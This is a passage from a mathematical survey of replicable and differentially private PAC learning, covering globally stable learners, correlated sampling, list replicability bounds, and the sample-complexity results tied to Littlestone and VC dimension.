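Before that stage, SOA(S) can vary from sample to sample. For example, when the concepts are lines in 100-dimensional space, two points are needed to identify the target. After seeing only one point x on the line, the algorithm predicts 1 at x and 0 elsewhere. If the points on the line have a continuous distribution and a typical sample contains exactly one of them, each run will usually return the indicator of a different point.

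### Guessing labels to force mistakes

Mark Bun, Roi Livni and Shay Moran solved this problem in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*. Their learner is globally stable, which means that without a shared seed it returns one particular accurate classifier with probability at least η, where η > 0 depends only on the Littlestone dimension d.

The learner compares the classifiers from two runs. In the example of the lines, one run has found the point x and another has found x′, so their classifiers disagree at x. The learner tosses a coin for the label of x. If the coin gives 1, which is correct, it produces a mistake that the sample did not contain, because the run that had found only x′ was wrong about x. The learner then gives that run x with label 1. The run now has two points of the line, so it returns the target.

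If the coin gives 0, the run that found x receives a label that contradicts its own data. There may be no hypothesis that fits the resulting sequence, so Bun, Livni and Moran extend the algorithm so that in this case it changes only its prediction at the new point.

The general construction repeats the contest on several levels. A level-0 sample is empty. To build a level-k sample:

1. Build two independent samples of level k − 1, and append n fresh examples to each.
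2. Run the Standard Optimal Algorithm on both. If it returns the same classifier twice, start again with new samples.
3. Otherwise pick a point x where the two classifiers differ, and toss a coin for its label.
4. Keep the sample whose classifier gives x the opposite label, append x with the guessed label, and discard the other sample.

The learner draws a level k at random from 0 to d and builds a sample of that level. It then appends n fresh examples and returns the classifier that the Standard Optimal Algorithm produces from the combined sample.

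Every guessed example causes a mistake, so a level-k sample causes at least k mistakes. No level beyond d is necessary, because if all the guesses in a level-d sample are right, the algorithm has made d mistakes on correctly labelled data and returns the target.

### Why some classifier recurs

Let g_k be the probability that all guessed labels in a level-k sample are right. If both samples from the level below are free of wrong guesses and the new coin also falls right, the new sample is free of them too. Ignoring repeated attempts for the moment, this gives

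g_k ≥ ½ · g_(k−1)², with g_0 = 1.

The resulting bounds are 1/2, 1/8, 1/128 and 1/32,768 for the first four levels, and in general 2^(−(2ᵏ − 1)).

The probability that all k guessed labels in the surviving sample are correct may be less than 2^(−k), because earlier guesses affect which sample survives. When the guessed label for x is correct, the run that was wrong about x survives, and a run with wrong guesses in its past is more likely to be wrong. To rule out this bias, the proof requires correct guesses in both competing samples, and hence in the whole tree of 2ᵏ − 1 contests behind them.

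The repeated attempts are not a problem. If runs on some level often agree, that level already has a frequent classifier, because the probability that two runs agree is at most the probability of the most frequent classifier. Bun, Livni and Moran set the threshold for a frequent classifier at 2^(−2^(d+2)). Either some classifier reaches this threshold on a level below d, or runs agree so rarely on all those levels that the recursion holds almost unchanged and the target reaches the threshold on level d.

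A recurring classifier must also be accurate. Any classifier f that the learner returns labels the last n fresh examples correctly. If f has error e, the probability that it does so is at most (1 − e)ⁿ, so a classifier that recurs with probability η has error at most ln(1/η)/n. When η = 2^(−2^(d+2)), taking n = 2^(d+2)/α brings the error below α.

The learner picks k at random, so it picks the level with the frequent classifier with probability 1/(d + 1). It also stops if the repeated attempts use too many examples, which lowers the probability of outputting that classifier by at most another factor of 2. The learner therefore outputs some particular accurate classifier with probability at least 2^(−2^(d+2) − 1)/(d + 1). For d = 2 and α = 0.1, the bound on the sample size is about 1.3 billion examples, and the guaranteed probability is 1 in 393,216. For d = 3, the bound grows to about 7 ·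 10¹⁴ examples.

The first version of the paper claimed a probability of 2^(−O(d)), but the argument contained an error, and the authors corrected the bound to the double exponential. The main theorem only requires η to be positive for every finite d. *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022) states that a class has finite Littlestone dimension if and only if, for some fixed η > 0, it has an η-globally stable learner for every α and β. This equivalence is for realizable data; with arbitrary labels, global stability fails for every infinite class.

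### From a recurring classifier to a replicable one

A globally stable learner may return its most frequent classifier only once in a million runs, while a replicable learner must return the same classifier almost always. The random cut-off from the single-point example can turn the first kind of learner into the second if we apply it to the frequencies of classifiers instead of the frequency of a label.

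1. Run the globally stable learner on many independent samples and collect the classifiers it returns.
2. Run it on many further samples, and record how often each collected classifier appears.
3. Draw a cut-off t uniformly between η/4 and 3η/4 from the shared seed, and keep the classifiers whose frequency exceeds t.
4. Return the first of these in some fixed order.

Suppose, for example, that η = 0.30 and three classifiers have probabilities 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, while all others are very rare. The cut-off t lies between 0.075 and 0.225, so a run always keeps the first classifier and drops the third. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.001, two runs can keep different lists only when t is within 0.001 of 0.12, which happens with probability about 1.3%.

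In general, at most 8/η classifiers have probability η/8 or more. If all estimates are accurate to within τ, two runs can disagree about one of these classifiers only when the cut-off falls within τ of its probability. The cut-off has a range of length η/2, and these values take up at most 2τ of it. Two runs therefore keep different lists with probability at most 32τ/η². A precision τ of order ρη² is enough, and reaching it takes about 1/(ρ²η⁴) runs, up to logarithmic factors. The kept classifiers are accurate by the same argument as before, with a slightly larger n.

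The cost is polynomial in 1/η and therefore doubly exponential in d, but it is finite and does not depend on the size of the domain. This proves the other half of the main theorem: *every class with finite Littlestone dimension is replicably PAC learnable.*

### Following both labels instead of guessing

The double exponential comes from guessing. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy*, avoided it by following both labels of a doubtful point and returning a list of classifiers. (They quote the single exponential from the earlier version of the paper by Bun, Livni and Moran, so they improved on the corrected bound by more than they state.)

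The main concept is irreducibility. A class is irreducible if, for every point x, fixing one of the two labels at x leaves its Littlestone dimension d unchanged. The class of single points is irreducible because fixing the label 0 at any point leaves d = 1. The class of thresholds on 1,023 points is not irreducible, because fixing either label at the point 512 lowers d from 10 to 9.

In an irreducible class G, the Standard Optimal Algorithm always predicts the label that preserves the dimension. Let H be an irreducible subset of G with the same dimension. Any label at x that preserves the dimension of H also preserves the dimension of G. The opposite label cannot, since two labels never both preserve the dimension. The algorithm therefore makes the same predictions for H, G, and any class between them.

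This property can make two runs with different samples return exactly the same function. Take the set of hypotheses with training error at most a, and the smaller set with training error at most a − Δ. If the sample has at least on the order of d/Δ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, the set of hypotheses with true error at most a − Δ/2 lies between these two. If the two sets defined by training error also have the same Littlestone dimension and the smaller is irreducible, the classifier that the learner computes from the smaller set equals the classifier of the middle set, which depends only on the distribution.

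There are two ways in which this can fail:

- The dimension may drop between a and a − Δ. The learner then repeats the test with a − Δ in place of a. The dimension can drop at most d times, so Δ of order α/d is small enough. This is why one data set needs about d³/α² examples.
- The smaller set may not be irreducible. Then there is a point x at which both labels lower the dimension, and the learner continues separately with each label. Since x can depend on the sample, the proof uses a stronger condition, in which every tree of k questions has a path of answers that leaves the dimension unchanged.

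The branches form a tree with at most 2^(Õ(d²)) leaves, and each leaf contributes one classifier to the list. The distribution determines d + 1 special classifiers, and with high probability at least one of them is on the list. By the pigeonhole principle, some fixed one of these special classifiers is on the list with probability of order 1/d. For single points, d is 1, so the two special classifiers are the candidates from the opening example. If the target point has probability above a, only the target has error at most a. If the point has probability below a, infinitely many hypotheses have error at most a, and the algorithm predicts 0 everywhere.

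The classifiers on the list need not belong to the class, just as the indicator of a single point is not a line. Ghazi and colleagues also make their private learner proper, so that it outputs only hypotheses from the class. They show that for each classifier the original learner outputs, the class contains a small set of hypotheses such that, for every distribution, at least one of them differs from the classifier with probability at most α. The size of this set depends on the class and α. The learner can then use fresh examples to select a good hypothesis from the set.

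### Choosing from a very long list

A recurrence probability of 1/d is much higher than 2^(−2^(d+2)), but the learner now returns a list of about exp(d²) classifiers. With L classifiers on each list, up to 4L/η classifiers can have a frequency of at least η/4, and each of these makes part of the range of t unusable. The cut-off on frequencies would therefore require estimates with a precision proportional to 1/L.

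Badih Ghazi, Ravi Kumar and Pasin Manurangsi reduced the number of samples needed in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*. Their learner replaces the sharp cut-off with a random choice that strongly favours frequent classifiers. It first collects the classifiers that appear on at least a fraction η/2 of the lists, then estimates the frequency Q(h) of each classifier h on fresh lists. It then draws one with probability proportional to e^(γQ(h)), where γ is of order log(L/η)/η for fixed β.

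Small errors in the estimates hardly affect these probabilities. If every Q(h) is accurate to within τ, each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2γτ), however many classifiers there are. Classifiers with frequencies near the lower limit η/2 may be in one run's collection but not another's, but this does not matter because the classifier with frequency η has far more weight than all the borderline ones combined.

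Two runs now have similar distributions, but independent draws from them would usually differ. Correlated sampling uses the shared seed to make the draws coincide. The seed provides an endless sequence of pairs (h, u), where h is a random function from the whole set of possible classifiers and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Each run returns the first h for which u is below the probability that the run gives to h. This produces a correct draw from the run's own distribution. Runs with distributions P and Q disagree only if the first pair that at least one of them accepts is unacceptable to the other. The probability of this is at most the sum of |P(h) − Q(h)| over all h. (The proof assumes a finite domain, so that a random h exists; Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi note that the infinite case needs more elaborate tools.)

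A precision τ of order ρ/γ is therefore enough, and estimating all frequencies to this precision takes about γ² · log(L/η)/ρ² lists. For fixed ρ and β, this is

log³(L/η)/η².

With L = exp(d²) and η of order 1/d, it comes to about d⁶ · d² = d⁸ lists.

Bun and colleagues put the cost of one list at d⁶ · log²(1/β)/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which leads to a total of d¹⁴. They then reduced the number of lists with a replicable search for frequent classifiers whose cost grows with log² L instead of log³ L. This makes d⁴ · d² = d⁶ lists and gives the bound

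n = Õ( d¹² · log³(1/β) / (α²ρ²) ).

For d = 10, the factor d¹² is a trillion, while 2^(2^(d+2)) has 1,234 digits. Converting the private learner of Ghazi and colleagues directly into a replicable one would roughly square its sample size, giving the same power of d but a worse dependence on α.

The exponent 12 is probably higher than even this method needs. In the proof overview by Ghazi and colleagues, a single list takes about d³ examples, and the complete private learner, which uses d³ lists, takes d⁶. With d³ in place of d⁶, the same calculation would give d⁹. More recent bounds are lower, close to d².

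### How many different classifiers must a learner return?

Without a shared seed, we can measure stability by the length L of the list that a list-replicable learner needs. Every classifier on the list must have error at most α. For single points, L = 2 is enough because the learner outputs only the target or the all-0 function.

List replicability is another form of global stability. If L classifiers account for nearly all of a learner's outputs, one of them appears with probability close to 1/L or higher. Conversely, one can run an η-globally stable learner many times and return the most frequent classifier. With high probability, this is a classifier that the original learner outputs with probability close to η or higher, and there can be at most about 1/η such classifiers.

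The list must contain at least v classifiers. Chase and colleagues proved this for α < 1/v, and *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (2023) gave a weaker bound of about v/2 for every α < 1/2. In *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem*, Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026) used a geometric argument to prove the bound v for every α < 1/2.

1. Take v points that the class shatters, and write the labels as +1 and −1. Describe a labelled distribution on these points by a vector w, in which the absolute value of each entry is the probability of a point and the sign is its label. These vectors form the surface of a v-dimensional body, which one can deform into a sphere.
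2. For each pattern h of v labels, mark the region of distributions for which the learner returns h with noticeable probability. The regions cover the whole surface, and they are open because these probabilities change continuously with w.
3. A pattern h on the list has error below 1/2, which means that the sum of w_i·h_i is positive. Its region therefore lies in one open hemisphere.
4. By a theorem that Blondal and colleagues prove for this purpose, whenever finitely many such regions cover this sphere, some v of them have a common point. For the distribution at this point, the learner returns v different patterns with noticeable probability.

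For v = 2, the surface is a closed curve and the theorem reduces to the fact that disjoint open arcs cannot cover it, which is the same argument as for the coin.

The lower bound v cannot be improved in general, because Chase and colleagues give a learner with a list of exactly v classifiers for the class of all functions on v points. The learner keeps the observed labels of points that appear often enough and uses a default label for the rest. With the points sorted from most to least probable, it almost always keeps the labels of the first j points for some j from 1 to v, so only v classifiers are likely. The lower bound also implies that learners without a shared seed cannot reach the same η > 0 for all classes with finite d, which resolves a question raised in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*. A learner that reaches η has a list of about 1/η classifiers, and this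 list must have at least v members, so η must shrink as v grows.

A finite Littlestone dimension d always allows a finite list. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices*, reports an upper bound of (d + 2)^d on the list's size, proved by Blondal, Hatami, Lalov and Tretiak. For d = 10 this is about 6.2 · 10¹⁰, far less than the double-exponential bound from the original construction.

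Some classes need a list exponential in d. One example has M hypotheses and 2ᴹ points, one point for each subset of the hypotheses. A hypothesis labels a point 1 exactly when it belongs to that point's subset. The Littlestone dimension d is at most log₂ M, as for any class of M hypotheses. But *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* proves that a list for this class needs at least 1 + ⌊M/2⌋ classifiers, even when α is only slightly below 1/2. When M = 1,024, d is 10 and the list needs at least 513 classifiers.

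The example's domain has to be enormous. Zhang proves that M hypotheses on N points never require a list longer than 805 · ln(2M) · ln(2N), so they can require a list of order M only if ln N is at least of order M/ln M.

A long list of classifiers does not by itself make replicable learning require many samples. Without a shared seed, the most frequent classifier on a list of L may appear in only one of every L runs of the underlying learner, so seeing it again takes about L runs. With a shared seed, two executions of the replicable learner can use correlated sampling to select the same classifier, provided they have similar estimates of how likely each one is. Estimating all L probabilities to a given precision takes a number of runs that grows with log L. For a list of (d + 2)^d classifiers, the logarithm is only d · ln(d + 2), or about 25 when d = 10.

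A learner with a short list can still need many examples. Chase and colleagues showed that thresholds on N points need a list of only two classifiers for every N, although d grows with log N. Their learner must detect differences in error of order α/N², so its sample size increases with N. Some increase is unavoidable because a learner with a list of two can be converted into a globally stable learner with η close to 1/2, and then into a private learner, which needs at least on the order of log* N examples.

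## Does the Littlestone dimension say how many samples are needed?

The Littlestone dimension d determines whether a class is replicably learnable, but it gives only an upper limit on how many examples this takes. For fixed α, β and ρ, about d² examples are enough on any countable domain, up to logarithmic factors. Some classes need close to this many, and others need far fewer. Thresholds on N = 2^65,536 points have d = 65,536, so d² is about 4.3 billion, but their sample complexity grows only like a power of log* N, and log* N is 5 for this N. Even d and the VC dimension v together do not determine the sample complexity.

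The d² bound comes from private learning. A replicable learner can be made private with few extra examples, and the impossibility proof used this conversion. Bun and colleagues also found a way to turn a private learner into a replicable one, which roughly squares the sample size.

### From a private learner to a replicable one

Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one example, but replicability compares runs on two samples that may differ in all n examples. Applying the privacy definition once per example allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of as much as e^(εn), so this approach would require ε well below 1/n. Bun and colleagues show that an ε of about ρ/√n is small enough, because the two samples come from the same distribution and most of the changes cancel.

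For example, we can privately estimate the bias of the coin from the first section by adding random noise to the fraction of heads. The noise has typical size 1/(εn) and follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponentially falling tails. Changing one flip shifts the fraction by at most 1/n, and the noise hides this shift.

1. The fractions of heads in two runs differ by at most 1/√(2n) on average.
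2. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For two Laplace distributions of size s with centres t apart, it is at most t/(2s). For the two runs, this is at most ε√(n/8) on average.
3. With correlated sampling, both runs use the shared seed to draw from their own distributions. They return different answers with probability at most twice the distance, which is ε√(n/2). This equals ρ when ε = ρ√(2/n).
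4. The noise then has typical size 1/(ρ√(2n)). It stays below α/2 with probability at least 1 − β/2 once n ≥ 2 ln²(2/β)/(α²ρ²).

The dependence on α and ρ is the same as for the randomly shifted grid.

For a general private learner, imagine that the n examples enter one at a time. Each can raise or lower the logarithm of an output's probability by at most about ε. When the examples are random, these steps behave like a random walk. Their typical total is ε√n instead of εn, plus a drift of order ε²n. A theorem by Rogers, Roth, Smith and Thakkar makes this precise, and Bun and colleagues apply it with

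ε = ρ/√(8n ln(1/ρ)) and δ ≤ ερ⁶/n².

For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, ε is about 0.000016 and δ must be below about 2 · 10⁻²⁵. Such a small δ is feasible because the number of samples a private learner needs usually grows only with log(1/δ).

With these values, the output hardly depends on which sample the learner received. Let Q be the distribution of the output when the sample is itself random. Q depends on the data distribution but not on any particular sample. For all but a fraction O(ρ) of samples S, and for every set E of outputs,

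Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^(O(ρ)) · Q(E) + O(ρ).

This property is called one-way perfect generalization. Almost anything an observer can infer from the output also follows from the data distribution alone.

The proof compares the learner's output on S with its output on an independent sample. By the theorem of Rogers and colleagues, any event that involves both S and the output has a probability at most 2ᵏ times as large as it would have if the output came from an independent sample, plus γ. Here k is of order ρ and γ is of order ρ³. Call an output bad for S if the learner returns it on S more than 2^(2k) times as often as Q does, and let p be the probability that the learner returns an output that is bad for its own sample. An output from an independent sample is bad for S with probability at most 2^(−2k)·p. Therefore

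p ≤ 2ᵏ · 2^(−2k) · p + γ, and so p ≤ γ/(1 − 2^(−k)),

which is of order ρ². By Markov's inequality, all but a fraction O(ρ) of samples lead to a bad output with probability at most O(ρ).

On two typical samples, the learner's output distributions are both within O(ρ) of Q, so correlated sampling makes the two draws coincide with probability 1 − O(ρ). Each run still draws from the private learner's output distribution on its sample, so the accuracy does not change.

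### Why the sample size is squared

Suppose a private learner needs C/(αε) examples, where C depends on the class. The conversion requires ε to be about ρ/√n, and n appears on both sides:

n = C/(αε) = C√n/(αρ), and so n = C²/(α²ρ²).

This calculation omits logarithmic factors. The square arises because a larger sample requires a smaller ε, which in turn requires a larger sample.

The same happens for a private learner that needs n₀ examples and works only at ε = 0.1. We can collect K·n₀² examples and run the learner on a random n₀ of them. Each example is chosen with probability 1/(K·n₀), which reduces ε to about 0.1/(K·n₀). Multiplying by the square root of the new sample size gives 0.1/√K, so K has to be of order 1/ρ², and the total is about n₀²/ρ².

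For some statistical tasks, a replicable algorithm must use about the square of the number of examples a private one needs. Bun and colleagues consider estimating the biases of k coins at once, where each example is one flip of every coin. Without any stability requirement, on the order of log k examples are enough. A private algorithm needs about √k examples, and a replicable one needs about k.

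The conversion preserves the number of examples better than it preserves computing time. Known methods for correlated sampling can take exponentially long, and Bun and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, some tasks have no efficient conversion. In their example, each data point is an encryption of the same secret bit, and the task is to return any encryption of that bit. Anyone can refresh a ciphertext, which means turning it into a new random encryption of the same bit, so a private algorithm can pick one of the ciphertexts at random and refresh it. An efficient replicable algorithm, with its seed fixed, would have one canonical ciphertext for the bit 0 and another for the bit 1. An attacker could then break the encryption by computing both with the public key, refreshing an unknown ciphertext many times, running the algorithm on the results and seeing which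 canonical ciphertext it returns.

### Fewer examples for private learners

The first general private learner, by Bun, Livni and Moran, needed a number of examples doubly exponential in d. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues reduced this to about d⁶/(α²ε) with their method of irreducible classes.

*Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) improved the bound to about d⁵/(αε). The earlier method lowers the allowed training error in equal steps, which takes about d³/α² examples per data set. Lyu's version multiplies the allowed error by about 1 − 1/(3d) at each step, so the learner needs to know each error only to within a relative precision of order 1/d. Estimates of small probabilities fluctuate little, so about d³/α examples are enough. The refined use of irreducibility also removes one factor of d from the total.

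Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, reached a bound that is almost linear in d:

n = O( (d·log(d/(αεδ)) + log(1/β)) / (αε) ).

The learner uses a variant of the exponential mechanism, a standard tool for private selection. The original mechanism takes a fixed list of candidates, gives each a score, such as the number of examples it labels correctly, and picks one with probability proportional to e^(ε·score/2). Changing one example changes every score by at most one, so the probabilities change little. But an infinite class has no fixed finite list. If the learner builds its list from the sample, removing one example can remove a candidate, and returning that candidate would reveal that the example was present.

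Moran and Yan add a bonus to the score that makes such candidates very unlikely. Their main example is the class of linear subspaces of dimension at most d, such as lines and planes through the origin. A point has label 1 if it lies in the unknown subspace. The candidates are all subspaces of dimension at most d that some of the positive examples span. A candidate scores one for each positive example it contains, and it gets a bonus

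λ = 1 + (2/ε)·ln(8/δ)

for every dimension it lacks. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, one dimension less is worth about 319 examples.

Suppose we delete an example u and a candidate V disappears because the remaining examples no longer span it. The remaining examples in V span a subspace W with one dimension less. W stays on the list and contains all the remaining examples in V, so its score is at most one lower than V's, but its bonus is higher by λ. The mechanism therefore gives V at most δ/8 times the weight of W. Since V is the span of W and u, each W corresponds to at most one lost candidate. The lost candidates have total probability at most δ/2, which approximate privacy permits.

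The bonus can reduce accuracy, because the mechanism may choose a subspace that is too small. But the dimensions of the candidates differ by at most d, so the bonus can outweigh at most about dλ missed examples. There are at most (en/d)^d candidates, which adds a term of order d·log(n/d)/ε to this bound. On realizable data, missed examples are the learner's only mistakes, because every candidate lies inside the true subspace. For a small enough total error, n must be of order d·log(1/(αεδ))/(αε) for fixed β.

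### A rank for every class of finite Littlestone dimension

A general class has no dimension to count, so Moran and Yan define a rank to use instead. A classifier h need not belong to the class, but any d + 1 of its labels must agree with some hypothesis in the class. To find the rank of h, we fix its labels on a few points and take the Littlestone dimension of the hypotheses that agree with them. The rank is at least r if, for every j from 1 to r, this dimension is at least j whenever we fix at most d + 1 − j labels.

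In the class of single points, where d = 1, the all-0 function has rank 1, because fixing the label 0 at one point still leaves infinitely many hypotheses, with Littlestone dimension 1. The function that is 1 only at a has rank 0, because fixing the label 1 at a leaves just one hypothesis. For subspaces in a space of more than d dimensions, the rank of a subspace is d minus its dimension.

The candidate list must cover every labelling of the sample points that the class allows. Every classifier of rank r has a fixed set of at most d − r points that distinguishes it from all others of equal or higher rank. For each labelling, the learner goes through the classifiers that produce it, from the highest rank to the lowest, and chooses each one unless it agrees with an already chosen classifier on that chosen classifier's distinguishing points. If a candidate disappears after a change in the sample,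 some candidate of higher rank has replaced it, just as W replaced V.

Moran and Yan use majority votes to show that this procedure does not choose too many candidates. If several classifiers of rank s agree almost unanimously at every point, their majority vote has rank at least s + 1, so the procedure would have considered that vote earlier and skipped some of the classifiers. Any large enough family of classifiers with a bounded Littlestone dimension contains such a nearly unanimous group. Therefore at most (4(d + 1))ᵗ lost candidates can have the same replacement t ranks higher. To compensate, the bonus must be larger by a term of order log(d)/ε, which explains the factor log d in the bound.

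### About d² examples for a replicable learner

Inserting this learner into the conversion of Bun and colleagues gives a replicable learner with

n = Õ( (d + log(1/β))² / (α²ρ²) )

examples. Neither paper states this bound, but it follows directly from the two theorems. The factor d² replaces the d¹² of the earlier bound. The following table shows what squaring does to each private learner, with logarithmic factors and the dependence on β and δ omitted.

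| Private learner | Private examples | Replicable examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bun, Livni and Moran | doubly exponential in d | doubly exponential in d |
| Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues | d⁶/(α²ε) | d¹²/(α⁴ρ²) |
| Lyu | d⁵/(αε) | d¹⁰/(α²ρ²) |
| Moran and Yan | d/(αε) | d²/(α²ρ²) |

No bound that depends only on d can be much better for fixed α, β and ρ. Learners whose two classifiers must agree at every point need at least on the order of v² examples, so a class with v = d needs at least on the order of d².

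Like the earlier proof with correlated sampling, the conversion of Bun and colleagues requires a finite set of possible outputs, which a finite domain guarantees. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* removes this requirement for countable domains. A countable domain has only countably many samples, so there are countably many output distributions, and the paper shows how to couple all of them through one seed. The coupling does not change the distributions, so the bound of about d² also holds for infinite classes on countable domains.

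On an uncountable domain, such as 100-dimensional real space, the known bounds are much higher. The random cut-off on frequencies still works, but with lists of about exp(d²) classifiers it needs a number of examples exponential in d², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A private algorithm can find a frequent element in such lists without this exponential number of examples. Bun and colleagues ask whether replicable algorithms need exponentially more examples than private ones for this problem on infinite domains.

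### Thresholds need far fewer

For thresholds on N points, d is about log₂ N, so the general bound is about log² N. Impagliazzo and colleagues gave a method that uses a number of samples exponential in log* N, and asked whether a polynomial in log* N was possible. Bun and colleagues showed that it is by converting a private learner into a replicable one.

The private learner solves the interior point problem: given a data set of numbers, return any value between the smallest and the largest. An algorithm by Kaplan and colleagues does this privately with about (log* N)^1.5/ε numbers, up to a factor that depends on δ. To learn a threshold, one can apply it to the m largest examples with label 0 and the m smallest examples with label 1. Any cut between the smallest and largest of these 2m points mislabels at most m examples. If the whole sample has at least about m/α examples, this is a small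 enough fraction. Squaring the cost gives a replicable learner with

n = Õ( (log* N)³ · log²(1/β) / (α²ρ²) ).

Later private algorithms reduced the exponent. Dharangutte and Sanyal cite a bound close to log* N for intervals, which include thresholds. Squaring it gives about (log* N)² samples for fixed α, β and ρ. The lower bound from the impossibility proof is log* N, up to a logarithmic factor.

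The Littlestone dimension d can therefore be far larger than the sample complexity. If N is a tower of exponentials 2^(2^(2^…)) of height h, learning thresholds takes at most about h² examples, while d is a tower of height h − 1. This gap is also why it matters to convert private learners into replicable ones directly. If the private learner uses n examples, direct conversion gives a replicable learner that uses n². Using the private learner only to show that d is finite, and then building a replicable learner from d, could take a tower of examples, because d may itself be a tower of height about n.

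### Can v and d together fix the cost?

Thresholds have v = 1, while the classes known to need d² examples have v = d. This suggested that the number of examples needed depends on d only through log* d, and otherwise on v. Several researchers conjectured that a private learner needs a number of examples at most polynomial in v and log* d. Yan proved this for all classes with v = 1. Moran and Yan still described the general question as open in October 2026.

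In the same month, Dharangutte and Sanyal showed that v and d cannot determine the private cost exactly. For any v and d with 1 ≤ v ≤ d, they construct two classes that have these same dimensions:

- The first consists of v separate rows of points, with an independent threshold on each. It needs about v·log*(d/v) private examples.
- The second also contains arbitrary labellings and a long row of thresholds, but its hypotheses cannot combine the two independently. It needs only about v + log* d private examples.

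For v = log* d, the costs are about v² and 2v.

The first class needs many examples because the requirements of independent problems add up. For each row, there is a distribution of data sets on which any private learner with too few examples mislabels a constant fraction. Dharangutte and Sanyal combine one such data set per row into a single large one. For any one row, the examples in the other rows are extra input that is either fixed or random, so the learner is still private for that row and still mislabels a constant fraction if it has too few examples there. Adding the mistakes over all rows shows that the total sample must be about as large as the sum of the separate requirements. The same argument works for more familiar classes, such as boxes in k dimensions with N possible values on each axis. These contain independent thresholds, so a private learner needs on the order of k·log*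 N examples, which matches the best private learner up to logarithmic factors.

The known conversions do not carry the separation over to replicable learning. They give a lower bound of about v·log*(d/v) for the first class and, by squaring, an upper bound of about (v + log* d)² for the second. Since (a + b)² is at least 4ab, the upper bound for the supposedly easy class is never below the lower bound for the hard one, so these bounds leave open whether the two classes need different numbers of samples for replicable learning.

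The example was also consistent with the conjecture, because v·log*(d/v) is a polynomial in v and log* d. A month later, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) disproved the conjecture in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. For every L ≥ 4, they construct a finite class with v = 2 and d = L for which every private learner, even an improper one, needs on the order of L·log L examples. This holds for α = β = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1). Moran and Yan's bound is therefore the best possible in terms of d, up to a constant factor, even among classes with v = 2.

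### Lines on a stack of sheets

The construction starts from the class of lines, this time in the plane, where v = d = 2. It uses a stack of sheets with a line on each. Every line after the first is a shifted copy of the line on the previous sheet, and the shifts are part of the target. An example on a later sheet consists of a point and a list of claimed shifts. Its label is 1 only if the point lies on that sheet's line and the list is correct.

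A positive example on the second sheet thus also gives information about the first. If it has the point (2, 9) and the shift 4, then (2, 5) must lie on the first line. But knowing the first line does not reveal the next shift, so an adversary in online prediction can force a new mistake on every sheet, and d grows with the number of sheets. However, v stays at 2, because among any three examples that can all be positive, one on the highest sheet and one other determine all the lines up to that sheet, and so the label of the third example.

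This class is still easy to learn privately. Every positive example translates into a point on the first sheet, so the learner can use the whole sample to find a single line. Stemmer and Tsfadia prevent this by hiding which sheets belong to the stack.

Each sheet in their final class has a name, which is a set of words. A hidden nested sequence of m = L − 2 sets,

F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ … ⊂ F_m,

supplies the examples. If one knows all the sets except F_j, exactly r = (m + 1)⁴ sets could fill the gap, and they add disjoint groups of new words to F_(j−1). The lists on the sheets now allow a point to move from a sheet to any sheet whose name is a subset, but they do not show which of these subsets belong to the hidden sequence. The family of names is built so that, among any three of them, some two already determine the smallest set in the family containing all three. This keeps v at 2.

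### Why privacy makes the hidden sequence hard

A simpler task is to name any word in the largest set F_m. Without privacy, one example is enough, because every word on its sheet is also in F_m. A private algorithm has to find such a word without relying much on any one example.

Every word in F_m first appears at some level j, meaning it is in F_j but not in F_(j−1). In the hard distribution, half of the examples are blank and the rest are spread evenly over the m levels, so each level has n/(2m) examples on average.

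1. Erase all examples from level j. The r possible sets for this level are then equally likely and add disjoint groups of words. The algorithm names a word that first appears at level j with probability at most 1/r.
2. Restore the erased examples. If there are N_j of them, privacy with ε = 1 allows this probability to grow by a factor of at most e^(N_j), plus a term proportional to δ.
3. If n ≤ m/4, the average of e^(N_j) is below 1.25. For δ ≤ 1/n, adding the probabilities over all levels gives less than 0.68.

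An algorithm that succeeds with probability 0.8 therefore needs more than m/4 examples. A smaller δ, such as n^(−1.1), adds the factor log m.

We still need to show that an accurate classifier for the sheets would solve the word task. Someone who has only the names of the sheets can choose the lines and lists, create labelled examples from them and run the learner. The target also includes a secret key for each sheet D, a number that affects the lines only on sheets whose names are disjoint from D.

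To test whether D could be F_m, one replaces D's key with many other values and measures how well the learned classifier fits each resulting target. If D is disjoint from F_m, a wrong key changes the lines on the hidden sheets, so the classifier fits the original key best and the test discards D. If D is F_m, the key has no effect on any training example, so the classifier contains no information about it and the test discards F_m with probability below 1%. With high probability, F_m survives and every other surviving set shares a word with it. All words have the same length, and each set of words prescribes certain letters at certain positions. One can therefore build a word in F_m by taking, at each position, a letter that some surviving set prescribes there.

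The class is finite but enormous. For L = 6, constructing the words takes four steps, and the number of words already has 1,748 digits after the second. The size M of the class is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with L, so the lower bound is only about log* M. Stemmer and Tsfadia also give a smaller class with v = 2 that needs on the order of log log log M private examples.

### The consequence for replicable learning

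The theorem carries over to replicable learners through the conversion from replicability to privacy. Suppose a 0.01-replicable learner for the class uses n examples and has an error of at most 0.1, with a small constant failure probability. The conversion with ε = 1 and δ = 1/L² gives a private learner that uses O(n·log L) examples. For this δ, Stemmer and Tsfadia's lower bound is still of order L·log L. The two logarithms cancel, which leaves

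n ≥ c·L

for some constant c > 0. This result is again a combination of two theorems, since Stemmer and Tsfadia consider only private learners. It rules out any upper bound for replicable learning that is a polynomial in v and log d, and so also one in v and log* d.

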